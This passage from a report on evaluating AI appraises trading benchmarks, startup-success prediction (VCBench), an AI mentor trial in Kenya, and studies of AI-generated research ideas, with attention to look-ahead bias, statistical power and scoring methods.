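Wang applied this method to six models in a benchmark that replays three periods of the American stock market: the rise of 2026 up to November, the long fall of 2022, and the crash and recovery of 2020. Each agent started with $100,000 and could hold shares in up to ten of 56 large companies. After every fifth trading day it received prices, indicators and news, and its orders went through at the next morning's opening price. Most models played each period both with real company names and with the names hidden.

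The table shows average returns with names hidden. The trend-following rule is a simple program that buys shares that have been rising.

| | 2026 | 2022 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models, lowest to highest | −0.6% to 8.1% | −8.4% to 1.4% | 0.9% to 25.4% |
| S&P 500 index fund | 12.1% | −18.6% | 17.2% |
| Trend-following rule | 19.0% | −5.9% | 67.4% |

All six models lost less than the index in 2022 because they held a lot of cash. In 2020 the agents moved into cash at the wrong time. They had 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak, 14% at its lowest point, and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery.

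The trend-following rule beat every model in 2026 and 2020, but it was the best of five textbook rules, and an investor couldn't have known in advance which one to pick. The other four rules earned between −6.5% and 4.9% in 2026, and four of the six models beat all of them.

None of the 91 runs had a significant alpha, and the largest absolute t-statistic was 1.79. In the median run, exposure to the market and to three styles accounted for 78% of the return. This share ignores whether each part is positive or negative, so if market exposure adds 8 points and alpha subtracts 2, exposure accounts for 80%.

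The lack of a significant alpha in any single run is weak evidence that the models lacked skill, because an alpha estimated from one year of returns has a standard error of about 7.2 percentage points. Even a large true alpha of 5% a year would usually go undetected. The average alpha over all runs, which is more informative, was −2.3% a year, with a 95% range from −4.7% to 0.1%, so the models as a group probably had no edge worth paying for.

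Wang tested small and mid-size models that answered one prompt per decision, without tools. The strongest models of late 2026 might do better, especially if they could do their own research.

### Two kinds of luck

Two runs of the same model that differed only in the seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart. Rerunning a model with the same seed also changed its return, by 5.4 points on average, although Wang had made small changes to the code between some of these runs. In this benchmark the seed fixes the made-up company names but not the model's random choices, which probably explain much of the difference.

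Running each model more times can reduce the effect of this kind of luck. If results are normally distributed, the 5.2-point average difference implies that single runs have a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. At the usual 5% false-positive rate and 80% power, detecting a gap of 8.7 points between models takes about five runs per model, and detecting a gap of 3 points takes about 37.

As with the simulated companies, though, extra runs in one market don't account for the luck of being in that market. A model that tends to buy technology shares will do well in every replay of a year when those shares rise, so an evaluator also needs to test models in more years or markets.

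### Ranking by return or by selection

*From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on Chinese shares from January 2024 to April 2026. The models saw only price and volume data, with company names and dates hidden. The researchers split each return into what came from the overall market, from nine investment styles, and from the choice of individual shares.

Claude Opus 4.7, for example, returned 51.8% on average, while the index returned 36.9%. The market contributed 35.0 points of the model's return, style 16.6 and selection only 0.2. No other model had a positive selection score. The table shows six of the ten models.

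| Model | Median return | Rank by return | Points from selection | Rank by selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.3% | 1 | −0.7 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 61.3% | 2 | −14.9 | 6 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | 61.0% | 3 | −4.7 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.8% | 4 | 0.2 | 1 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.3% | 5 | −7.4 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | −24.2% | 10 | −77.8 | 10 |

The sharp divergence that Zhu and colleagues report between the two rankings occurs only near the top. The last four models are in the same order on both lists, and the correlation between the full rankings is 0.83. GPT-5.5 drops from second to sixth partly because the return column gives the median run and the selection column gives the average. By average return, GPT-5.5 was only fifth, so it probably had at least one poor run.

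All ten agents got a similar boost from the market and from investment styles, so most of the differences in their returns came from the shares they picked. Ranking the agents by return therefore showed fairly well which were better. Beating the index was poor evidence that an agent was good, because only one of the five models that did so earned even slightly more than its market and style exposures alone would have returned.

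The four worst selectors also traded the most, at more than 1.6 times the rate of any other model. This fits the excessive trading in Alpha Arena, though heavy trading could be a result of poor choices as well as a cause.

### Remembering the future

Replaying market history avoids the long wait for a track record. The evaluator gives the agent only the data available on some past date, records its orders, then moves to the next date and repeats. Replaying two years of trading takes a few days at most, and the evaluator can later test newer models on the same market data.

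However, a language model's training data may cover what happened next. A model asked in 2026 how it would have traded in March 2020 has already been trained on text about the crash. Researchers call any use of information from after the test date look-ahead.

Wang measured this memory directly by asking GPT-5.6 Luna how particular shares had moved during 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. The model got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. Its guesses had a correlation of 0.69 with the true ranking of the moves. For periods after its training cutoff (the date its training text ends), the correlation was 0.25, which could be due to chance.

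Published results seem to have benefited from such memories. Ren and colleagues report that AI traders in the study *Profit Mirage* had Sharpe ratios 51–62% lower after the training cutoff than before it. One well-known agent, FinMem, lost about 72% of its return when researchers reran it on later data.

Performance may also drop at the cutoff because the later market was harder. A simple trading rule with no memory can serve as a control. If the agent's Sharpe ratio falls from 2.0 to 0.9 and the rule's falls from 1.2 to 1.1, hindsight is a likely explanation. If both fall by half, the market probably changed.

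FINSABER, another study that Ren and colleagues describe, found that earlier tests of AI trading strategies typically used three to eight shares over a few months. When it tested such strategies on more than 100 shares over 20 years, including companies that later failed, most of their reported advantage disappeared. The strategies were too cautious in rising markets and too aggressive in falling ones. The poor results are more convincing because most of those 20 years came before the models' training cutoffs, so memory should have helped.

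### Detecting hindsight

Researchers can test for hindsight without waiting for new data. Ren and colleagues describe a test that estimates, for each company and date, how likely it is that the outcome was in the model's training data. The model's forecasts were better where this likelihood was higher, but this pattern disappeared for dates after the training cutoff. In another study, a model given company reports from 2019 named COVID-19 as a risk. Telling it to ignore later events didn't help.

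HindsightBench gives a model the same economic data with the true date, a false date or no date. If the answer changes with the date, the model is using memorized information about that period. All six models from 2026 did this. Their knowledge also ended three to six months before the cutoff their developers stated. A test that starts at the stated cutoff therefore avoids months the model has memorized, but comparing results before and after that date will underestimate the effect of memory, because some of the "before" months are also new to the model.

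A model that remembers market history doesn't always profit from it. GPT-5.6 Luna remembered 2022 well, but showing it the real company names didn't improve its forecasts for that year. In Wang's trading runs, real names raised the return by 1.3 points on average, but mainly because the agents bought more shares overall. An evaluator therefore has to measure both what a model remembers and whether that memory affects its trades.

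### Testing only after the cutoff

The simplest remedy is to use only data from after the cutoff. This rules out memory but again leaves only a short track record. Ren and colleagues cite DeepFund as an example, in which one of nine models made money over 24 trading days while the S&P 500 fell 6.9%.

The conclusions of such short tests can easily change. The first version of another benchmark, StockBench, reported that most models failed to beat a strategy of buying and holding shares. The revised version reported that most models beat this strategy, but it had returned only 0.4%.

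Each new model also has a later training cutoff, so the market history usable for testing it starts later. If two models were released a year apart, an evaluator may have very few months of data on which to test both fairly.

### Hiding names and dates

Zhu and colleagues replaced company names with labels such as "asset_0006" and dates with day numbers, much as some researchers anonymize startup founders' profiles. When real names were visible, one model bought shares in the distiller Kweichow Moutai partly because it was a "liquor leader", although the data contained only prices and volumes. When names were hidden, the reasons it gave referred only to the numbers. Given only a list of companies, the same model traded when the names were visible but otherwise kept all its money in cash.

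The researchers then asked ten models to identify the hidden companies and dates in 200 cases. Even with five guesses, a model named the right company in at most 10.2% of cases. It got both the company and the approximate date right in at most 1.5%.

This is good evidence for purely numerical data. News is harder to disguise, because a headline about a new iPhone identifies Apple without naming it. Ren and colleagues cite a study in which models worked out hidden names and dates from small clues. Wang also masked well-known people and products, but a market that loses a third of its value in 23 trading days still looks much like March 2020.

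Hiding names also removes knowledge that a trader could legitimately use, such as which companies make computer chips, so a hidden-name test may underrate a model that is good at analyzing businesses. But names can also distract a model. In one study that Ren and colleagues describe, trading on GPT-3.5's readings of headlines earned higher returns after researchers removed the company name, even for periods covered by the model's training data.

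### Models trained on older text

Researchers can also train a separate model for each year, using only text published by then. Its training data contains nothing about later events, so it can be tested with real names. Ren and colleagues describe one family of these models, ChronoGPT-Instruct, whose trading strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, compared with 1.53 and 1.76 for two ordinary models on the same task.

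If hindsight explained the whole gap, 54–62% of the ordinary models' apparent skill would still be genuine (0.95 / 1.76 and 0.95 / 1.53). The true share could be higher, because the ordinary models may also be better at reading news.

The method works well for testing whether news can predict returns, but it is much less useful for evaluating a current product. A version of the latest Claude or GPT model retrained only on text up to 2019 would differ from the original in more than its knowledge of later events.

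### News at the minute it appeared

A replay's data can also give the agent information from the future. Suppose a company announces good results at 16:05, five minutes after the market closes. Many replays match news to prices by date, so the agent sees the announcement and buys at the 16:00 price, which no real trader could do.

Wang tested a simple rule that buys a share after good earnings news and bets against it after bad news. With news matched by date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade. When the replay showed each headline only after its publication and traded at the next opening price, the rule lost 0.067% per trade. The difference came from the 178 headlines published after the market closed. Trades on those headlines seemed to earn an average of 1.03% when matched by date, but lost 0.083% with the correct times.

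The AI agents also gained nothing measurable from the news. They tended to buy shares with positive headlines, but two models earned about as much when Wang removed the headlines or swapped them between companies. Prices had usually moved before the agents could trade. Within about an hour of an earnings announcement, the share price had moved by 0.40% on average, and Wang found no reliable gain after that.

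A replay with correct timestamps can still reveal later prices to the agent through an error elsewhere in the code. To look for such errors, Wang replaced everything after a chosen day with random data and checked whether anything the agent had seen up to that day changed. Wang then planted 48 leaks to test the check. The check found only 36 of them when the chosen days fell at fixed points in the period, but all 48 when the chosen days were ones on which the agent traded.

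Publication time also only approximates when a trader could have acted. Professional firms react within milliseconds, while a reader of a free website may see the same headline minutes later.

### Scoring each decision

A year of trading provides only one yearly return but may contain hundreds of decisions. Wang compared each decision with random alternatives by replacing the share 1,000 times with another from the same industry on the same day.

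For example, suppose an agent buys shares in a chip maker, and they beat the market by 1.2% over the next five days, while the average chip maker beats it by 1.5%. A random pick from the same industry would have done better on average. Comparing the shares with the industry average removes the luck of being in a rising industry and leaves the agent's choice of company.

Without skill, a run's decisions would rank at the 50th percentile of these random versions on average. The 91 runs averaged the 54th percentile. Seven were above the 95th percentile and six were below the 5th, while chance alone would put about four or five at each end. Shares that the agents sold beat the market by 0.32% over the next five days, which means many of the sales were too early.

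Even 9,101 decisions leave some uncertainty, because shares tend to move together and decisions on the same day are not independent. The average decision lost 0.10% relative to the market over the next five days, with a 95% range from −0.30% to 0.09%. At the top of that range, a gain of 0.09% every five trading days would add up to about 4.5% a year above the market, which many fund managers would welcome.

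The method also doesn't measure some kinds of skill. An agent gets no credit for picking the right industry or for selling everything before a crash. Wang partly addressed this by also replacing the agents' holdings with shares from any industry, which put their returns at the 55th percentile on average. The size of each purchase matters too, since an agent can be right about most shares and still lose money by betting heavily on the wrong one.

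Evaluators can score forecasts in the same way. ThinkAdvisor describes a benchmark on which ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of earnings estimates 68% of the time in the last quarter of 2025. To interpret that figure, an evaluator needs to know how well a simple guess would have done. If 70% of the estimates went up, for example, someone who always guessed "up" would have beaten ChatGPT.

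### Would a working strategy stay public?

Public contests may understate how well AI can trade, because anyone with a profitable system has a strong reason to keep it secret. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, argues this in Magis' *When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It* and finds the public results so far indistinguishable from chance. ThinkAdvisor adds that public contests lack a large fund's private research and fast trading systems, so the same models might do better there. This is plausible, but no public result could then disprove the claim that secret AI traders are doing well.

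Publishing a successful trading strategy can make it unprofitable, because when many traders buy on the same signal, they push up the price until little profit remains. Ren and colleagues cite a study in which language models' readings of headlines predicted the next day's returns, but the predictions got worse as more people used such models. Chess programs don't have this problem, since they play just as well after their code is published.

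This makes it very hard to confirm a published edge by waiting. Suppose a strategy has a true Sharpe ratio of 0.5 at publication, and the ratio halves every two years as others copy it. The expected t-statistic of its later record would peak at about 0.5 after three and a half years and then decline, never coming close to 2. An evaluator would have to test the strategy in many separate markets at once, before its edge faded.

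## Startup founders: predicting success and testing advice

An evaluator can rerun a year of share prices but not the founding of a company. Two kinds of test avoid this problem by measuring only part of what founders and investors do. In the first, a model reads about real founders from the past and predicts which succeeded. In the second, researchers give an AI's advice to a random half of several hundred firms and compare the two halves' profits. A prediction test takes hours because the outcomes are already known, while an advice trial takes months. A model that does well on one may do badly on the other, since it could recognise promising founders without knowing what they should do next.

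### Nine thousand founders

*VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) contains 9,000 profiles of founders, mostly of American companies started between 2010 and 2018. Each profile gives the new company's industry and the founder's degrees, earlier jobs and any earlier company the founder had sold or listed on a stock exchange. The model must predict whether the founder succeeded, using only this information from before the founding.

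A founder counts as successful if the company sold or went public at a value above $500 million, or raised more than $500 million from investors. Founders count as unsuccessful if their company raised between $100,000 and $4 million at the start but did not sell, go public or raise substantial further funding within eight years. By these rules, 810 founders (9%) succeeded.

A company that sold for $100 million seems to fit neither definition. If the dataset leaves such companies out, it lacks the hardest cases to classify. A company that raised $500 million and then collapsed counts as a success. A company worth $600 million counts as much as one worth $100 billion, although the largest companies provide most of an investor's returns.

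Language models may have memorized what became of a founder, just as they have memorized past share prices. In an early trial, OpenAI's o3 used a web search to identify a biotechnology founder in less than two minutes from job titles and phrases such as "consumer genomics unicorn". The researchers therefore deleted dates, places, and the names of people and companies. They replaced each university with its world ranking, gave job lengths and the values of earlier sales as ranges, and merged 314 industry labels into 61. After each change, they asked models to identify the founders and removed anyone a model had named at least twice.

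They then tested whether models could identify 300 successful founders from their profiles. Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search identified 77.0% of them before these changes and 15.1% afterwards. For DeepSeek-R1, which had no web access, the share fell from 17.2% to 1.3%. The researchers published half of the 9,000 profiles and kept the rest private for scoring.

### Precision, recall and F0.5

A model that called every founder a failure would be right 91% of the time, so the share of correct answers says little. VCBench uses two other measures:

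precision = successful founders picked / all founders picked

recall = successful founders picked / all successful founders

It combines them into one score:

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

The 0.5 gives precision twice the weight of recall. Chen, Ternasky and colleagues justify this by arguing that backing a bad company costs an investor more than missing a good one. That is debatable, because a bad investment can lose only the money put into it, whereas a good one that was missed might have returned a hundred times as much. *LLM-AR* (2025), which describes another system for predicting founders' success, uses F0.25, which gives precision four times the weight of recall. The last column of the table shows what the F0.25 score would be for some of the nine models tested on VCBench.

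| Model | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | F0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 29.1% | 16.2% | 25.1% | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37.6% | 8.4% | 22.1% | 31.2% |
| o3 | 42.4% | 7.0% | 20.9% | 32.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.2% | 59.0% | 20.1% | 17.9% |
| GPT-5 | 53.7% | 4.3% | 16.2% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.1% | 3.0% | 11.8% | 28.1% |
| Calling everyone a success | 9.0% | 100% | 11.0% | 9.5% |

GPT-4o ranks first by F0.5 but fifth by F0.25, so the top model depends on how much weight the evaluator gives to missed successes. DeepSeek-V3 has the highest precision, but its F0.5 is barely better than that of a program that predicts success for every founder.

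A high precision can hide a very low recall. Mahesh, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning*, quote a precision of 59.0% and an F0.5 of 16.2% for GPT-5. Rearranging the formula gives the recall:

recall = 0.25 × precision × F0.5 / (1.25 × precision − F0.5) = 0.0239 / 0.5755 ≈ 0.042

So GPT-5 missed about 96 of every 100 successful founders. The 53.7% in the table may differ from the 59.0% because it covers a different set of profiles, but both versions imply a recall of about 4%.

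The published results for each part of the dataset show that GPT-5 picked only 64 of the 9,000 founders and was right about 35 of them. With so few picks, its true precision could be anywhere from about 42% to 67%, and small leaks matter more. If GPT-5 could recognise 1.3% of the successful founders, as DeepSeek-R1 did, about ten of its 35 correct picks might have come from memory. Chen, Ternasky and colleagues checked for such recognition in the part of the data where precision was unusually high. They found no founder's name in the models' answers, which is reassuring, but a model could recognise a founder without saying so.

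### From 9% to 1.9%

About 1.9% of real startups reach this level of success, compared with 9% of those in the dataset. The researchers raised the share so that each test would contain enough successes. But precision falls when successes are rarer, as with the word-counting test for bestsellers. The table shows what GPT-5's results would be for 10,000 founders from each population, assuming that it picks the same percentage of successes (4.3%) and of failures (0.35%) in both.

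| | VCBench | Real market |
|---|---|---|
| Successful founders | 900 | 190 |
| Successes picked | 39 | 8 |
| Unsuccessful founders | 9,100 | 9,810 |
| Failures picked | 32 | 35 |
| Precision | 55% | 19% |

GPT-5's precision falls from 55% to 19%, while its advantage over picking at random rises from about 6 times to about 10 times, so an evaluator can't assume that either figure carries over. Even 19% is probably too high, because the real market includes companies with middling results, whose founders are presumably harder to tell apart from the most successful founders.

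*Predicting Founder Success Without an LLM*, a 2026 study, reports a precision of 25.1% and mistakenly describes it as roughly 13 times better than the average venture capital fund. The multiple seems to come from dividing 25.1% by 1.9%. The calculation used in the table gives a market precision of about 6%, or three times the average.

Comparisons with human investors have a similar problem. In the real market, 3.2% of the startups chosen by the investor Y Combinator succeed, as do 5.6% of those chosen by leading venture capital firms. Chen, Ternasky and colleagues scaled these figures up in proportion, which puts the leading firms at about 26.5% on VCBench. The method in the table gives about 23%, the figure that Mahesh and colleagues use. GPT-4o's 29.1% is higher than both, but the investors never read these profiles. They chose among companies that approached them, met the founders, and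 sometimes lost the best companies to a rival. Having investors read the same 9,000 profiles would provide a real human baseline.

### Newer scores and a simple rule

*When Career Data Runs Out* (Ihlamur, 2026) reports that the best F0.5 on the VCBench leaderboard had reached 36.6% by April 2026. The top system learned from rewards for correct predictions. The second-place system, which scored 34.0%, writes and revises its own investment rules. Members of the group that built the benchmark made both systems, so an outside entry would be more convincing.

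Ihlamur's own program, which uses 28 facts about each founder's career, scored 28.1% on the private half of the data. It correctly picked 73 of the 405 successful founders there and wrongly picked 151 others. On a smaller sample, simply picking every founder who had already sold a company or taken one public did about as well, scoring 28.9%. That was more than GPT-4o scored on the full dataset. Most of a model's apparent skill at predicting which founders will succeed may therefore come from identifying those who had succeeded before.

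The other 84% of successful founders in that sample had no such record, and Ihlamur found almost nothing to distinguish them from founders who failed. After more than 120 experiments, he concluded that career data alone can't produce a score much above 30%. The two leaderboard entries make this doubtful. As with the reposted Twitter messages, one researcher's best predictor shows only that the highest possible score is at least that high. Still, a career history plausibly leaves out most of what matters, such as the idea, the rest of the team and the timing.

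Much higher scores are suspect. *From Limited Data to Rare-event Prediction* (Kumar, Yin and colleagues, 2025) used a similar set of 10,825 founders and reported a precision of roughly 80%, about ten times the base rate, with a recall of 36%. It also reported an average error below 4% in estimating how much money companies would raise. No investor could forecast funding that accurately from a founder's background. A language model had added public information to the profiles, and the paper describes no steps to hide identities, so some of the apparent skill may come from knowledge of what happened later.

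Even ordinary numbers can contain such hints. *PHBench* (2026) tests whether models can predict a startup's first large funding round from its launch on Product Hunt, a website where people vote for new products. One of its makers notes on Product Hunt's *Leading quant VC* page that the team collected the founders' follower counts in 2026. For older launches, these counts include followers the founders gained after raising money.

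### How well experts predict

Human experts have found it hard to predict which ventures will succeed, even with far more information than VCBench provides. *Are “Better” Ideas More Likely to Succeed?* (Scott, Shu and Lubynsky, 2015) studied a free mentoring service at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). When an entrepreneur joined, staff wrote a short, neutral summary of the idea and sent it to all active mentors, who were experienced founders and executives. Each mentor then said whether they wanted to work with the venture, and on average about six of 144 did.

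The number of mentors who volunteered measures how promising an idea looked. It had little chance to affect the venture's outcome, because entrepreneurs never learned the number and the service gave each venture only two to four mentors at first, however many had volunteered. Of the 652 ventures, 22.4% eventually had regular sales. When mentors' interest was one standard deviation higher, this chance was 3.8 percentage points higher, or about 26%.

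The mentors' interest predicted sales for ventures in areas such as medical devices, energy and hardware, but the researchers found no evidence that it predicted anything for consumer websites and business software. The later version of the study, *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation* (2020), reached the same conclusion with 537 ventures. Perhaps a reader can judge from a page whether a medical device would be useful, whereas an app's success depends more on fashion and on how well the team builds it. The mentors were choosing whom to help rather than making forecasts, so the study may understate what they could predict. Reaching regular sales is also much easier than building a $500 million company.

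The judges in YouWiN!, a Nigerian business plan competition, were looking for likely successes, and they did worse. *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard* (McKenzie and Sansone, 2019) followed more than 2,100 entrants to the competition, which gave 1,200 winners an average of almost $50,000 each. Trained judges spent 30 to 45 minutes on each business plan and scored it out of 100. Most winners were chosen by lottery from the semi-finalists, so the paper could compare scores with results separately for firms that received money and those that didn't.

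Three years later, the scores didn't predict which firms had survived or had higher sales or profits. Among winners, the scores were weakly related to the number of employees, but this link was no longer significant after the researchers controlled for grant size. Among non-winners, the part of the score that rated the owner's ability to manage predicted all four outcomes, mostly by predicting who would still have a firm.

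Statistical models using up to 566 facts about each applicant also predicted little. The best ones typically identified about 20% of the firms that ended up in the top tenth, while picking a tenth at random would find 10% of them.

The competition narrowed 23,844 applications to 6,000 before anyone wrote a full plan. Judges might have separated good from bad more easily among all the applicants, because luck matters more when competitors are alike. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether experts can spot a hopeless plan, but it does suggest that an evaluator shouldn't use experts' scores for AI-written business plans as a substitute for measuring profits.

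### Forecasts made before anyone knew

When models and people forecast the same unfinished cases, the models can't recall the outcomes, and their accuracy can be compared with people's. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) did this in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, using 30 technology projects on Kickstarter, a website where people fund products in advance. They collected all the forecasts between 31 October and 2 November 2025, while the campaigns were still running, and published them before the results were known. The models and people saw the same 500-word summaries, which left out product names and the amounts raised so far.

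Nineteen models compared every pair of projects, once in each order, and predicted which would raise more money. A group of 346 managers divided the same comparisons among themselves, and three investors with business degrees ranked all 30 projects on paper while on camera. A rank correlation of 1 means a perfect forecast, and 0 means no relationship between forecast and outcome. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.74, compared with 0.45 for the best investor, 0.04 for the worst and 0.19 for the managers' combined ranking. Gemini ordered 79% of pairs correctly, and the best investor 67%.

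The test included only 30 projects and three investors. Gemini's lead over the best investor narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and because Gemini was the best of 19 models, its score may partly reflect luck. But most versions of GPT-5 scored between 0.67 and 0.71, so the result doesn't depend on Gemini alone.

The order of the human forecasters changed when they were scored on how much money their top five picks had raised, as a share of what the true top five raised. The managers scored 85% and the best investor 50%. This measure depends heavily on a single project, because the most successful campaign raised $481,926, about 41% of the true top five's total. Nobody who left it out could score above 59%. A good score may therefore reflect one correct guess, even in a test with 870 comparisons.

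The method is quick because Kickstarter campaigns end within weeks. But the money raised shows what buyers thought of a campaign, and some well-funded projects never become lasting companies. With VCBench's definition of success, the same method would take eight years.

### An AI mentor in Kenya

A good forecast helps an investor choose a company but doesn't show its owner how to run it. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of AI advice with 640 small-business owners in Kenya, whose businesses included poultry farms, food stalls and computer shops. Half of the owners, chosen at random, could ask an AI mentor built on GPT-4 for advice on WhatsApp as often as they liked. It answered each question with three to five practical suggestions. The other half received a standard business guide, so that both groups had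 some help and the same reason to report good results.

The owners answered three surveys before the trial and four over the two months after it began. The AI mentor's estimated average effect on a combined index of weekly and monthly sales and profits was 0.05 standard deviations, with a 95% range from −0.06 to 0.16. The trial found no clear average effect, though a modest gain or a small loss remains possible.

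The average combined two opposite results. Among owners whose businesses had been below the median before the trial, the index fell by 0.09 standard deviations, equivalent to nearly 10% of sales or profits. Among those above the median, it rose by 0.19, or about 15%. The gain is less certain than the loss, because its 95% range runs from −0.02 to 0.38. Otis and colleagues had planned this comparison in advance, and they report in the appendix that the difference between the groups remained significant after a correction for testing several hypotheses.

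The researchers changed their explanation as they analysed more of the data. The 2024 version suggested that weaker owners did worse because they asked about harder problems. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, finds no such difference in the questions or in the AI's answers, and attributes the gap to which advice the owners chose to follow. For example, one owner may lose money by following the AI's suggestion to cut prices, while another picks a better idea from the same list.

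These results come from an old model, GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and the trial ended that November. *The Real AI Divide Isn't Who Uses It Most*, from Harvard's HBS AI Institute, where one of the researchers works, also places the trial early in the generative AI era. A current model might make fewer bad suggestions, which would help weaker owners most. It might also give more persuasive advice without knowing any more about the local market.

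Csaszar and colleagues describe two experiments from 2026 that suggest the way people use the advice matters. In one, using a language model changed how broadly and deeply people thought about a strategic decision but didn't necessarily make their forecasts more accurate, especially under time pressure. In the other, the design of the assistant affected whether people examined its suggestions or just accepted them. As described, these experiments measured forecasts, confidence and beliefs, so their results can't be used to update the Kenyan estimate of the effect on profits.

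### How many firms a trial needs

The average effect in Kenya was uncertain because firms' profits vary so much. For a trial that compares two groups of equal size, the number of firms needed in each is approximately

n = 16 × variance / effect²

Researchers often take the logarithm of profits so that a few large firms don't dominate the results. Suppose log profits have a standard deviation of 1 and the advice raises them by 0.15, or about 16% higher profits. The trial then needs 16 / 0.15², or about 700 firms in each group. The 16 is 2 × 7.85, rounded, as in the comparison of a person and an AI running vending machines. An effect half as large would need four times as many firms.

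By this rule, a study with about 320 firms in each group, like the Kenyan one, could reliably detect only effects of about 0.22 standard deviations or more. The researchers could detect smaller effects because they surveyed each firm several times and took its earlier results into account. Judging by the width of their 95% range, this improved precision roughly as much as doubling the number of firms would have.

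Comparing the effect on weaker firms with the effect on stronger ones takes more data. Each effect is estimated from only half the firms, and both estimates are uncertain, so detecting a difference of 0.15 takes about 2,800 firms in each group.

Logarithms also have a drawback, because zero profit has no logarithm and a profit near zero has an extreme one. Otis and colleagues used profits in shillings instead for this reason. Before the trial, monthly profits averaged 19,550 shillings with a standard deviation of 23,420. Under the rule, a trial needs about 1,000 firms in each group to detect a 15% increase in one month's profits.

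### Typical firms and exceptional ones

A trial like this can show whether advice helps the owner of an ordinary shop, but it provides very little evidence about founding an exceptional company. The owners had already chosen their businesses, and they decided which suggestions to follow. Two months is also too short for a small firm to become a large one.

A longer trial with more firms would help only if it were very large. Suppose AI advice doubled a startup's chance of reaching VCBench's level of success, from 1.9% to 3.8%. Detecting that difference would take about 1,200 startups in each group, according to the formula for comparing two novel-writing systems, and researchers would have to follow them for eight years. Few of the owners in Kenya were trying to grow that much.

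The statistical methods that make such trials precise also hide exceptional results. Suppose 700 firms each earn $100 a month, and AI advice makes one of them grow a hundredfold while the rest stay the same. The group's average profit rises by 14%, but its average log profit rises by only 0.007, far too little for the trial to detect. Otis and colleagues capped the highest 1% of values to keep a few large firms from determining the result. When they capped the highest 5% instead, the estimated average effect went from 0.05 to −0.01, though neither figure differs clearly from zero. Capping is sensible for judging whether a typical owner should use the AI. An investor looking for the one firm that grows a hundredfold would want the uncapped figures, but in a trial of this size those depend mostly on luck.

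## Research ideas rated before and after they were carried out

Following a startup to its outcome takes years, so evaluators would like to score an idea before anyone carries it out. Research ideas are a good test of such early scores because a researcher can carry one out in a few months. In two linked studies, experts rated ideas from people and from a language model, other researchers carried out some of them, and new experts rated the finished work. The model's ideas scored higher than the people's at first, but that lead disappeared in the ratings of the finished work.

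### Ratings on paper

For the first study, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, paid 49 researchers in natural language processing $300 each to propose a new way of prompting language models on one of seven topics. The researchers spent 5.5 hours on average, and the five best ideas earned a $1,000 bonus. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated 4,000 ideas for each topic, all but about 200 of which were near-duplicates. It then ranked the remaining ideas by comparing them in pairs. One group of 49 AI ideas came from the top of this ranking, and Si picked a second group by hand.

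All the proposals followed one template, and a language model rewrote them in a uniform style. In a small check, experts tried to tell AI ideas from human ones and were right half the time. Then 79 researchers wrote 298 reviews without knowing where the ideas came from. On a ten-point scale, human ideas averaged 4.84 for novelty, the agent's top ideas 5.64 and the hand-picked AI ideas 5.81. AI ideas also scored slightly higher for expected effectiveness and slightly lower for feasibility, but chance could explain those differences.

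The reviewers agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance. Si and his co-authors split the reviewers of each idea into two halves and checked whether both put it in the top or the bottom quarter. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the same measure, reviewers of full papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, agreed 66% of the time. The human ideas may also not have been their writers' best, since 37 of the 49 writers came up with theirs on the spot.

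### A hundred hours per idea

For the second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ideas. The researchers chose their preferred topics but were each randomly assigned an idea, without knowing whether a person or an AI had come up with it. They could change details of the experiments but not the core method. They had three months to deliver working code and a four-page paper, and spent an average of 112.6 hours on a human idea and 93.7 on an AI idea. Another 58 experts, who also didn't know the ideas' sources, then wrote 181 reviews of the results.

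| Average score out of 10 | Human, before | Human, after | AI, before | AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost between 1.0 and 2.0 points on each of the four scores, while the human ideas lost a noticeable amount only on the overall score. The drop was significantly larger for the AI ideas on all four. The human ideas finished ahead on every score, but none of those final differences is statistically significant when each idea counts once, so it is less certain that the human ideas were better in the end.

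Early scores were also a poor guide to which individual ideas would do well. The correlation between early and late effectiveness scores was 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ideas. With only 24 AI ideas, the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.54. Noise in the ratings also hides part of any real relationship:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of early score × reliability of late score)

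If both reliabilities were 0.5, a true correlation of 0.4 would be measured as 0.2. The early scores may contain more information than these correlations suggest, but an evaluator with only a few reviews per idea couldn't use the extra information.

Early scores are much cheaper to collect, which helps explain why evaluators still use them. One review of a written idea cost $25 and took about half an hour. Carrying out one idea and reviewing the result cost about $2,850 in pay, not counting computing costs.

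### Why the AI ideas lost their lead

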